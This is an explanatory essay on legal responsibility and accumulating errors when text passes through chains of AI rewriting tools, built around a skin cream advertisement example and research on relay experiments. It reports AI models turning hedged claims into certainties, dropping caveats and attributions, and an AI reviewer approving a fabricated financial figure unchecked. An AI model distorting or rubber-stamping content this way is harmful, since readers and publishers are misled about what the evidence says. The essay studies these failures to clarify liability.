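# Responsibility for content that passes through several AI rewriting tools

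## What a rewriting chain is and who takes part in it

A rewriting chain is a sequence of steps in which AI tools and people change a text and pass it on until someone publishes it. One tool may translate a report, a second may shorten it, and a third may turn the summary into an advertisement. Some of the people between the tools edit the text, while others only forward it. If the published version is false and harms someone, the people involved have to work out where the error came from, who should have caught it and who owes the injured person compensation.

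Each step is an ordinary use of AI. By June 2025, writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages to ChatGPT, and about two-thirds of those writing messages were requests to change an existing text, according to a summary by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute. These figures cover single requests, so they don't measure how often a text goes on to a second tool.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, give a formal definition of what they call a transmission chain. Write s₀ for the source text (the document at the start, against which people can check later versions), sₜ for the text after step t, T for the language model and C for its instruction. Then

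sₜ₊₁ ~ T(sₜ | C)

Each new version depends on the previous version, the instruction and some chance. The model has no record of earlier steps beyond what the text still contains, and the human reader gets only the last version. Ghafouri and Ferrara use the same instruction at every step to isolate the effect of repetition. In a commercial chain, the instruction changes from step to step, and often the model does too, but each tool usually works from the previous version alone.

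A rewriting chain produces a text, and every tool in it is likely to be the product of its own AI supply chain. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for the network of models, datasets and organisations behind an AI product. One of its examples is an app that summarises doctors' visits, which combines one company's language model, another company's further training and data from two hospitals.

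### The skin cream example

Suppose a company wants to advertise a skin cream it sells. Researchers have tested the cream and written a cautious report in another language. The company runs the report through two AI tools, an advertising agency uses a third, and an influencer the company pays uses a fourth.

| Step | Who or what acts | Text that leaves the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Researchers write the trial report | "The cream may reduce itching in some adults." |
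| 1 | Translation tool | "The cream can reduce itching in some adults." |
| 2 | Summariser | "Trial: cream stops itching." |
| 3 | Marketing assistant forwards it unread | No change |
| 4 | Agency's copywriting tool | "Clinically tested. Stops itching." |
| 5 | Agency forwards it unread | No change |
| 6 | Influencer's caption tool | "Clinically proven to stop itching." |

The influencer posts the caption with the company's name attached. A reader with a serious skin condition believes it, stops a prescribed treatment and is injured.

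The researchers wrote the source text. Their sentence was accurate, and they had no say in what happened to it afterwards. The marketing assistant and the agency are handlers, who pass a text along whether or not they read it. A signer presents the final text as its own, much as a lawyer answers to a court for a filing they signed. This example has two signers, because the influencer speaks in the post and the company advertises through it. The reader is at the end of the chain and has the most to lose and the least information.

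The toolmakers are the companies that supply the four AI tools, and a single tool may involve several of them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between the developer that builds a model, the deployer that integrates it into a service, and downstream operators that may add further processing. Some risks arise only when their contributions interact. Each organisation can also add its own standing instructions (system prompts) to the model, and *Position is Power* (2025) notes that the others will often be unaware of them. The copywriting tool in the example might carry an instruction to sound confident, and the agency would have no way of knowing.

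### Cause, duty and payment

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) draws on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to separate several meanings of "responsible". An actor can be a cause of an event, have a duty that comes with a role, be legally liable, or deserve moral blame. The questions that matter most for a rewriting chain are what made this happen, whose duty it was to do something, and who is liable. They come from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which makes similar distinctions, and are reproduced in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022).

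Several steps in a chain can cause the same error under a test from legal theory that Porter and colleagues suggest. The test counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the example, the summariser made the largest change by turning a possible reduction in some adults into a flat promise. The caption tool then turned "tested" into "proven". The handlers' failure to read the text may also count as a cause, if reading it would have led them to stop it. The injured reader must still connect the false caption to the injury by showing that it led them to give up the treatment.

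The summariser could be given the task of verifying content, but it could not have a legal duty to do so because, as Porter and colleagues note, no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons. If the company required its marketing assistant to compare every summary with the trial report, it was the assistant's job to catch the error, even though the assistant hadn't changed any of the text.

An employer's rule can create such a duty, but it does not automatically create a legal duty to the public. Statutes, contracts and professional rules can create others, and custom also matters. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft employees what they considered good and bad practice when colleagues sent them AI-supported work. In their open-ended answers, 630 respondents (63.6%) treated reading and verifying the work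 as the minimum a sender owes. Some added that a second AI pass did not necessarily count as a review. The survey covers one technology company and records what recipients expect, which may differ from what senders do.

If a court found that the assistant's carelessness had wronged the reader, the company would typically pay, because employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work (vicarious liability). Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024) adds that an actor can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the outcome. The employee's conduct must still have caused the harm.

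On these assumptions, the summariser made the main error, the assistant should have caught it and the company pays. Treating these three questions as one tends to push all the blame onto whoever is closest to the harm. Porter and colleagues call this the "liability sink" problem. Their example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was struck by an Uber test vehicle in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. In the skin cream case, the assistant and the influencer are the obvious candidates to take all the blame.

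### How courts decide who pays

Under fault-based liability, the injured person has to show that someone acted carelessly or knowingly. Negligence is the most common version in English-speaking legal systems. To win a negligence claim against the agency, the reader would have to prove that the agency owed them a duty of care, that it fell below the standard of a reasonable agency, that this failure caused the injury, and that the injury was of a kind the duty was meant to prevent. An agency that forwards a medical claim without reading it looks careless, but the reader would still have to prove the other elements.

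Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. The best-known example is liability for defective products, where a seller may have to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. The injured person must still prove the defect and the harm it caused. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes how product liability reaches all the parties in the chain of commerce and leaves them to settle who ultimately pays. Whether an AI tool or its output is a "product" is a separate question.

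A nondelegable duty falls between the two. Despite the name, its holder can hire someone else to do the work, but remains liable if that work is done carelessly.

In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), for example, the California Supreme Court held a driver liable for her mechanic's carelessness, though it accepted that she had not been negligent herself. Ramona Rath's brakes failed and her car hit Kathleen Maloney's, which was waiting at a traffic light. A mechanic had overhauled the brakes about three months earlier and had installed a hose so that it rubbed against a wheel. Rath had no warning, and only a mechanic could have spotted the fault. The court declined to make drivers strictly liable for brake failures, but held Rath liable because her duty to maintain the brakes was nondelegable.

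The court reasoned that the owner benefits most from the car, chooses the mechanic, can demand reimbursement from him and can insure against the risk. In a companion case, the California Supreme Court explained that an owner is not liable under this rule if she proves that she took reasonable care and that no employee or contractor was negligent, a defence that would fail under strict liability.

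If the skin cream company had a nondelegable duty to verify its health claims, it could not defend itself by saying it had paid the agency to check them. *Maloney* does not establish such a duty, however. The court relied on vehicle safety statutes and the grave physical danger of badly maintained cars, and those reasons do not readily extend to advertising copy.

Joint and several liability matters once a court has found more than one party liable. Suppose the reader loses $100,000, and the court assigns 50% of the fault to the company, 40% to the agency and 10% to the influencer. The company then goes bankrupt. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* explains that under several-only liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the reader can collect at most $50,000 from the agency and the influencer. Under joint and several liability, the reader can recover the full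 $100,000 from the agency, or even from the influencer, but never more than $100,000 in total. Whoever pays can usually seek contributions from the others, though a claim against the bankrupt company may recover little. The doctrine applies only in some US states, according to the definition of *joint and several liability* from IRMI, an insurance publisher.

### Why a chain differs from a single chatbot answer

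In a rewriting chain, each participant can assume that another has checked the content. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot a question knows that the answer came from a chatbot and that nobody else has looked at it.

In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer carried "Heat Index", a summer supplement that recommended books that do not exist. A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had relied on AI to assemble it for King Features, a syndicate owned by the publisher Hearst. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that he regretted not vetting the information more carefully, and the syndicate said that he had not disclosed his use of AI. Nobody at the Sun-Times's owner reviewed the section. "We falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process for this," its vice president of marketing said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago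 Sun-Times*. Fortune (2025) reported that it was unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing the material. The case shows how a text can pass through three organisations without anyone verifying it, but it offers little evidence about repeated rewriting because the errors appear to have entered at a single AI-assisted step.

More human attention does not necessarily help if it is not focused on the facts. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) reported that his book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He later discovered that 26 of its quotes were faulty.

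Even a handler who wants to check the content may be unable to, because they cannot see the source text. Elavsky and Bearfield (2025), in *Playing telephone with generative models*, demonstrated the problem with a chart about wage theft. They asked a chatbot to describe the chart, gave the description to a fresh session that drew a new chart from it, and repeated both steps. The original chart gave one value as ">19" because the estimate was a lower bound. The "greater than" sign disappeared, and in ChatGPT's version the value became 19.1. Someone who received only the later chart could not have known that the number had been a minimum.

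Elavsky and Bearfield call the lack of any means to test information "verification disability". It leads to "compelled reliance", where a person has no reasonable alternative to trusting what they receive. They offer their work as a provocation rather than a controlled experiment, but the mechanism they describe does not depend on how often it occurs. They also argue that people keep trusting a mostly correct system because doing so is generally more sensible than distrusting it every time.

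The influencer is in this position. Nothing in "Clinically tested. Stops itching." shows that a "may" and a "some adults" are missing, and she may not know that there is a trial report to ask for. She also can't count on later tools to restore the caution by chance, since most of the models tested in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) were more likely to raise a text's expressed certainty than to lower it.

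## What repeated AI rewriting does to a text

A single AI rewrite can change how confident a text sounds, even when the user only asked for a paraphrase. Belem and colleagues call this certainty distortion. In one of their examples, a radiology report gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. When the model Qwen3 paraphrased the sentence, it presented the disease as the cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating that disease too early.

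### How often one rewrite changes the certainty

The formal definition starts from a function c(x), which gives the certainty that a text x expresses on a scale from 0 to 1. If xₒ is the original text and xₘ is the model's version, the change in certainty is

δ(xₒ, xₘ) = c(xₘ) − c(xₒ)

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain than the original, and a negative δ means that it sounds less certain. Certainty distortion (CD) is the share of rewrites in a dataset D for which δ is not zero:

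CD(D) = E[1(δ ≠ 0)]

Here 1(δ ≠ 0) equals 1 if the certainty changed and 0 if it did not, and E is the average over all the rewrites. For example, if a model rewrites 100 sentences, raising the certainty of 30 and lowering that of 15, CD is 45%. CD doesn't measure whether the claims are true, so a model that turns "may" into "does" has distorted the certainty even if the stronger claim later proves correct.

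Because c(x) can't be observed, Belem and colleagues estimated the change directly by asking another model, GPT-5.4 mini, which of two texts stated its main finding more confidently. The model saw them labeled Text A and Text B, without being told which was the original, and answered on a five-point scale. It compared each pair twice, once in each order, and the pair counted as a tie if the model chose a different text each time.

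To check the judge, the researchers had 129 people compare texts from a set of 240 pairs. The participants often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge still matched the group's average opinion better than a typical participant did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34. An earlier version of the judge also compared 100 pairs that the researchers had generated to express equal certainty. It reported a difference in 13 of them, so some of the measured distortion is probably noise.

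The main experiment used 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, all in English. Five models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the findings as sentences for The New York Times and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty.

| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | Radiology: paraphrase | Radiology: simplified |
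|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of these changes are small. When the researchers counted only the cases where the judge found one text clearly more certain, the rates for news rewriting fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. The looser measure also counts changes such as "may be more important" becoming "can matter more", which resembles what the translation tool does in the skin cream example. Such a change matters more in a chain than in a single answer, because the next tool starts from the altered sentence.

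A larger model sometimes helps. In news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But the largest GPT-5.4 model did slightly worse than the smallest. These tests ran from March to May 2026, so they do not cover models released since.

The rates were also lower when the models worked on whole documents. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in 500 academic abstracts, and of 2% to 5% of the statements in 800 radiology reports. In the abstracts, they increased certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it. Belem and colleagues consider these results preliminary because they have not yet validated their method of matching claims across documents against human judgments.

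### Why certainty rises more often than it falls

On single scientific sentences, three of the five models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often. On radiology sentences, every model except Llama 3.3 raised the certainty more often than it lowered it.

The researchers tested whether this happened only because the texts were cautious, since a hedged sentence has more room to become confident than to become more hedged. They compared equally large groups of the least and most certain sentences. Four of the models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings but lowered it for only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones, a gap that the room for change does not explain.

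Shortening explains part of the increase in certainty. Hedges such as "may" and "the evidence suggests" are easy to cut without changing a sentence's topic, and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But the effect persisted among rewrites within one word of the original length, where several models raised the certainty in about 45% to 55% of their news rewrites.

The models may also have learned the habits of particular kinds of writing. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often adopted phrases from science journalism that express little doubt, such as "Scientists have discovered". But radiologists have established conventions for expressing degrees of uncertainty. A model that imitates each style would distort science news more than X-ray reports, which is the pattern these models showed.

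Another possible explanation is that training rewards confident answers. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which human raters penalised expressions of uncertainty, as did models trained to imitate them. That research concerned answers to questions, so it does not show that the same happens in rewriting. Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen claims they already treat as true, and found no meaningful correlation.

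The wording of the prompts probably matters too. The prompt for scientific paraphrases included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the original, which pushes the model to replace "may" with something else. The prompt for radiology paraphrases had no such instruction. The prompt for simplifying radiology sentences included instructions to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations, and four of the five models had their lowest distortion rate on that task. Scientific and radiology texts differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the prompts.

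### What better instructions and settings achieve

Belem and colleagues added three requests to their scientific prompts: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites. Only the third request roughly balanced increases and decreases in certainty.

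Despite that balance, about 40% of the rewrites changed the certainty, and an overcautious sentence sent to one reader does not help another who receives an overconfident one. The researchers suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that alter the certainty, which a company can do only if it still has the source.

Language models normally choose each word partly at random. Greedy decoding removes this randomness by always taking the most likely word. Under greedy decoding, distortion rose by 9% to 20% across the models, and most of the additional changes made the text more certain. A company might choose this setting to make its tools predictable, but the tools would then overstate claims more consistently.

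### Early stabilisation and continued drift

The same researchers then had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original. In the scientific findings, most of the change came with the first rewrite and the rates then levelled off, but in the radiology sentences, certainty kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of these sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five. The share of sentences that became less certain stayed nearly flat for every model.

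In one sequence, a report said that there "could be" small pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs), a later version said that they "may be present", and a still later one said that they "are present". No single step made a dramatic change, but radiology sentences that had become more certain than the original rarely moved back, so increases in certainty could accumulate over repeated rewrites.

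The medical texts contained more hedging that could be removed, with 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. Belem and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for the continued drift, but they did not run an experiment that isolates it.

The difference affects where a check is useful. If a text changes mostly at the first rewrite, comparing that version with the source will catch most of the damage. If the text keeps changing in later rewrites, someone who approves the first version can still publish a claim they never saw. The trial report in the skin cream example is a scientific text about a medical treatment, so it is unclear which pattern it would follow.

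### A hundred relays

Ghafouri and Ferrara ran a much longer chain of 100 steps and repeated it 100 times. At each step, they told Gemini 3.0 Flash to share "the important parts" of the text with the next AI agent. At the end of the chain, they told the model to share the information with a human reader.

The first text was an invented 195-word news story about a city called Riverside, which planned to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 details in it, including names, dates, figures, quotes and hedges. After 100 relays, an average of 8.8 details remained. Most of the loss happened within the first 20 relays, after which the number settled at around nine. The text shrank to about 50 words.

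The name of the city survived in every chain, and the City Council survived in half. Sums of money and quantities also lasted well as groups. Dates survived 35% of the time and the council's 6–3 vote 30% of the time. Percentages, quotes, hedges and people's claims disappeared fastest, with half typically gone within one to three steps. This last result matters most for ordinary rewriting chains, because a handful of steps, far fewer than 100, is enough for a text to lose caveats.

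A reader could still tell what the story was about, but much of what they would need to judge it was gone. In the original, a councilman who voted against the project warned that its budget was likely to increase. A version without his name, his quote and the word "likely" could present his prediction as a fact. Losing such attributions also helps an unverified claim gain authority. When the model was finally told to write for a human, it restored almost nothing because it no longer had the missing details.

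In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from extremely hesitant to absurdly confident. On a certainty scale from 0 to 10, the originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 relays, they had all moved close to 4.4.

This can be reconciled with the general rise in certainty that Belem and colleagues found if the starting point matters. Cautious sentences became more confident in both experiments. The most assertive sweetener texts called weight loss a "biological certainty" and a "mathematical fact", so a model could hardly do anything except tone them down. The tasks also differed, as one study had models express the same meaning in new words and the other had them give the important parts. Both studies suggest that AI rewriting would tend to overstate the findings of a cautious trial report. An advertisement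 that already exaggerates might become more moderate, though it would still not match the evidence.

Balanced discussions also became less balanced. A text about data privacy began with three perspectives, and after 100 relays an average of 0.91 were still recognisable. The models tended to replace "one perspective emphasizes" with a framework of principles or pillars, which hides the disagreement. An acknowledgement that every option had drawbacks appeared in all the original texts but in only 59% of the final versions.

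In another test, four arguments about a policy competed for space in one text. Arguments the researchers had classed as strong survived better than weak ones, and whether an argument supported or opposed the policy made little difference. When each argument was in a separate text, the advantage of the strong ones mostly vanished. A valid but unexciting point is therefore most at risk when it shares a text with a more striking one. This might apply to a list of side effects below a promise of relief, although the experiment did not test product information.

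### What human readers notice

Ghafouri and Ferrara also recruited around 200 people for each type of text and showed them either the original or the version the chain produced. Readers of the original library story answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Of the second group, 78% knew the cost of the project, but only 2% knew how many jobs it would create and 1% could identify the councilman who opposed it. They missed these details mainly because the details had disappeared before the text reached them, rather than because of poor memory.

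Readers rated the relayed versions of the sweetener texts as more credible than the originals, whether the original was hesitant or assertive. For the hesitant text, credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 on a seven-point scale. Readers also found its level of confidence more appropriate, and their willingness to share it rose from 3.19 to 4.20. They were no more willing to use sweeteners themselves.

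The recall and credibility questions concerned different texts, so these results don't show that the same readers knew less and trusted more. The originals were also artificial, because the researchers wrote them to express a particular level of certainty. Prose packed with "perhaps" and "theoretically" is unpleasant to read, so some of the added credibility may simply reflect a return to normal English.

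Readers did notice some kinds of loss. They rated the relayed library story as less informative, and a relayed text about a controversial campus speaker as much less balanced than the original. A text that has lost half its arguments can look thin, but missing hedges seem harder to spot. This is the influencer's problem in the skin cream example.

### Earlier experiments with translation and rephrasing

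Researchers had already seen facts change in long chains of older and smaller models. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, translated English documents into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 documents each from collections of book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. After each round, they split the English version into individual claims and had another model check them against the original.

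One news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. The model repeatedly translated it into Thai and back. By the tenth round, a bus was fined $50,000 after a rock fell from it. By the hundredth, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock. The number stayed the same, but the currency, what the money was for and who had to pay it all changed. Someone who checked only that "50,000" appeared in both versions would have found nothing wrong.

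On the news articles, factual accuracy fell four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen less Thai in training. Adding a weaker model to a chain generally made the results worse than the stronger model achieved alone, and texts translated through several languages lost facts especially quickly. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the exact rates are weak evidence of how current translation tools perform.

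Low randomness helped preserve accuracy in these experiments. With almost no randomness, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stabilised, whereas at the highest setting it kept falling. Greedy decoding had the opposite effect on certainty. Both findings can hold because the most likely wording may keep the facts but drop the hedge. A company that tunes its tools for factual accuracy therefore can't assume they will also keep the caveats.

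A second line of research concerns where a text ends up if the rewriting continues. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts. They told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At each step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

They borrowed the idea of an attractor from research on human culture. An attractor is a state towards which texts move from many different starting points. To find one, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

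final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text closer to an attractor at I / (1 − s), whose strength is 1 − |s|. For example, if I is 2 and s is 0.5, the attractor is at 4, and a text that starts at 10 moves to 7 after one chain, 5.5 after two and 4.75 after three. When s is 0, every text reaches the attractor after one chain, and when s is 1, there is no attraction.

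Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. The pull was weakest when models rephrased the text and strongest when they continued it. Toxicity quickly fell to almost nothing, while other properties changed less predictably. Some models made texts shorter over time and others made them longer, so repeated AI rewriting does not always shrink a text as it did the library story. Differences that appeared after many steps were often invisible after one, so a company cannot judge a chain of tools by testing each tool once.

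### How much the instructions explain

The main weakness of the 100-relay experiments is the instruction to share the important parts of a text, which makes the model leave something out at every step. Ghafouri and Ferrara also used only one model. They expect other models to show the same general patterns, but they did not test any.

The other experiments help separate the effect of this instruction from the effect of rewriting itself. Mohamed and colleagues found that stricter translation prompts preserved more facts, and the pull towards an attractor was weakest when the models only had to rephrase. Large losses of detail therefore depend heavily on what the user asks for. Changes in certainty are harder to attribute to a request to select content, since they also appeared in one-sentence paraphrases and continued when the prompt asked the model to preserve certainty.

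Changing the instruction can also alter a text more than repeating the same instruction many times. In one of the relay experiments, 96% of anxious social media posts still read as anxious after 100 steps. The final instruction, to share the post with a human reader, reduced this to 27%, and most of the posts then sounded hopeful. The tools in a commercial chain have different instructions, so any handover could cause a sudden shift like this. Experiments that repeat one instruction will miss most of these shifts.

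*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) raises a broader objection, based on an audit of 576 studies that use language models to simulate social behaviour. It concluded that 50.6% of the prompts imposed constraints that determined the outcome in advance. When given the instructions from these studies, six recent models correctly identified the purpose of the simulation in 65.2% of cases. When the researchers repeated five well-known types of experiment under stricter conditions, some effects vanished or reversed, including the gradual decay of messages in the telephone game.

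The stricter conditions include neutral instructions, but also agents with different backgrounds and lasting memory that take in a message and restate it in their own way. The result therefore doesn't show that the instructions alone cause the decay, but it does show that decay is not inevitable when language models pass on a message.

The audit's criticism is aimed at studies that treat AI models as stand-ins for people, and it applies most strongly to them. A rewriting tool isn't supposed to resemble a person. It usually has no memory of earlier versions, and its instructions are supposed to control what it does. These features spoil a simulation of human gossip, but they are normal in a commercial chain. The audit rules out using these relays as evidence that people would distort a message in the same way.

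*Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) points out that most earlier relay studies use translation or social content, and that few track facts a program can check automatically during a practical task. All of them also keep the format of the message fixed, according to the paper. No experiment described here follows a text through several formats, as happens in the skin cream example. Error rates in working agent systems are a separate matter, because those agents also act on what they receive.

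### Comparison with human rewriting

People distort texts too. Belem and colleagues cite studies of press releases, news and social media which suggest that people exaggerate around 30% of scientific findings when passing them on. According to older research that Ghafouri and Ferrara review, people also tend to simplify a message, make it sound more certain and separate it from its source when they retell it. Before AI, a translator, a press officer and a copywriter would have carried out the stages in the skin cream example.

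The certainty experiments come closest to a direct comparison of human and AI versions, because each scientific finding already had a matching sentence from a human-written news story. The judge model found a change in certainty in 23.9% of the human versions and in between 44.3% and 75.3% of the AI news rewrites.

The gap is large, but the comparison is uneven. The journalists worked from whole papers and may have spoken to the scientists, while the models received one sentence and had to produce one sentence. A journalist who read further might also have had good reason to state a finding more or less firmly. Belem and colleagues describe the comparison as a check on the size of the effect and do not claim to measure human and AI performance under equal conditions.

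There is even less evidence comparing people and models over longer chains. Earlier experiments show that repeated human retelling can preserve some features of a story while changing others, but Belem and colleagues know of none that isolates expressed certainty while people repeat the same rewriting task. Until someone tests people and models with the same sentences and instructions, it will remain unclear whether replacing a careful human editor with an AI tool makes a chain less reliable, or by how much.

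## How errors accumulate across AI agents and AI checkers

AI tools that rarely make mistakes individually can still produce an unreliable text when several are used in a row. Basic probability gives first estimates of how fast errors build up and how many an AI checker would catch. Experiments with AI agents (programs in which a language model works through a task over several steps) show that both estimates can be far off.

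### A formula for accumulated errors

Suppose a claim is correct in the source text. At each step, a tool turns a correct claim into a wrong one with probability e, and turns a wrong claim back into a correct one with probability r. A claim is wrong after the next step if it was already wrong and the tool failed to repair it, or if it was correct and the tool corrupted it. Writing pₜ for the chance that the claim is wrong after step t,

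pₜ₊₁ = pₜ(1 − r) + (1 − pₜ)e

Since the claim starts out correct, the chance that it is wrong after n steps is

pₙ = e/(e + r) × (1 − (1 − e − r)ⁿ)

If the tools never repair anything, r is 0 and the formula becomes

pₙ = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each of five tools corrupts 2% of correct claims and repairs none, the chance that an initially correct claim ends up wrong is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. A text with 20 such claims would contain about two errors on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

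The table compares this case with one where each tool repairs half of the wrong claims it receives.

| Steps | One claim wrong, no repair | At least one of 20 wrong, no repair | One claim wrong, r = 50% | At least one of 20 wrong, r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 33% | 2.0% | 33% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 87% | 3.7% | 53% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 98% | 3.8% | 54% |

As the chain gets longer, the risk per claim climbs towards 100% without repair, but with repair it never rises above e/(e + r), which is 3.8% here.

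In practice, r is close to zero when a tool doesn't have the source text. The agency's copywriting tool in the skin cream example receives "Trial: cream stops itching." It can't recover "may" and "in some adults", because many different trial reports could have led to the same summary. A tool can sometimes detect an error, for instance when two figures contradict each other, but it can't repair the error without the correct figure. It could soften every claim as a precaution, but that would introduce errors into the claims that were right.

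The 2% is only an illustration. It is probably low for changes in certainty, since every model Belem and colleagues tested on news rewriting made clear changes more often than that.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The skin cream text goes through six steps, but in two of them a person forwards it unread, which neither adds nor removes errors. If the four tools each corrupt 2% of claims, the risk per claim is 7.8%. Error rates also differ between tools. If the summariser corrupts 10% of claims and the other three tools corrupt 1% each, the risk is 1 − 0.90 × 0.99³, or about 13%, mostly from the summariser.

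Giving each step its own error rate easily fixes these problems. Errors that come in clusters are harder to deal with, as Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) found in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and music notation. They asked a model for a complex edit, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by category, and then for the reverse edit in a fresh session. A perfect model would return the original document. After ten of these round trips, or 20 steps, the three best models had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content.

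The formula assumes a constant e, but the losses did not build up at a constant rate. GPT-5.4 preserved 94.3% of the content in the first round trip. At that rate, 56% would be left after ten round trips, but 71.5% was. Short tests also predicted the results of long chains poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two steps (91.5% and 91.1%), but after 20 steps GPT-5 had fallen to 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1%.

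Laban and colleagues also found that, in individual documents, models often got through a round trip with almost no damage and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single later one. These sudden failures accounted for about 80% of the total loss. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the test, 38.1% of the chains had at least one such failure by the end.

The 87% figure calculated above depends on how errors are spread across texts. A 9.6% risk per claim could mean that nearly nine in ten texts contain an error, or that 9.6% of texts are wrong throughout and the rest are perfect. Real documents probably fall somewhere in between, which makes spot checks less reassuring, since a few clean samples may be a poor guide to the next text.

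The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly corrupted it, which is harder for a reader to notice. The results varied widely by field, and most models handled Python code almost perfectly. These results also go out of date quickly. GPT-4o preserved only 14.7% of the content after 20 steps, and GPT-5.4 came out 16 months later, so models released since then may do considerably better.

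One early error can also produce many later ones. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives the example of a chain of four AI agents that writes financial reports. The first agent puts Boeing's cost of goods sold at $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second calculates an 8.3% rise from the false number, and the third attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. The fourth reviews the report without seeing any source documents and approves it for its "sound reasoning". The formula would treat the cost, the percentage and the explanation as three separate risks, even though the second and third errors followed from the first.

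The effect of an error depends on how many agents rely on it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, using three Qwen models in six arrangements of agents. The agents answered questions that required combining facts from several documents. The researchers planted a factual error either in the input that all the agents shared or in the input of just one. The shared error lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, compared with about 2 to 4 points for the error given to one agent.

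Some of these arrangements let the agents vote or debate, so the others could overrule an agent that had been misled. Voting and debate did not protect them from an error they had all read. A mistake by the first tool in a rewriting chain is more like this shared error, because every later tool builds on it.

### Teams with a central checker

People often suggest putting one agent in charge of checking the others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, arrangement and set of tasks. The tasks included financial analysis, web research and software repair. In independent teams, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, a coordinating agent assigns the work and cross-checks the results before combining them.

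The paper's best-known result is that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of only 4.4. These factors are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of the text the agents produced. They are not ratios of wrong answers. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent.

On average, a single agent completed 46.6% of the tasks, centralised teams 46.3% and independent teams 37.0%. The central checker roughly made up for the losses caused by dividing the work, but centralised teams did no better than a single agent.

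Central checking did reduce some kinds of error. One is what Kim, Gu and colleagues call context omission, the failure to carry over a fact that the current step needs. Its rate was 15.8% to 25.2% with single agents, 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. Losing a caveat in a rewriting chain is a similar failure. Calculation errors fell less, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%.

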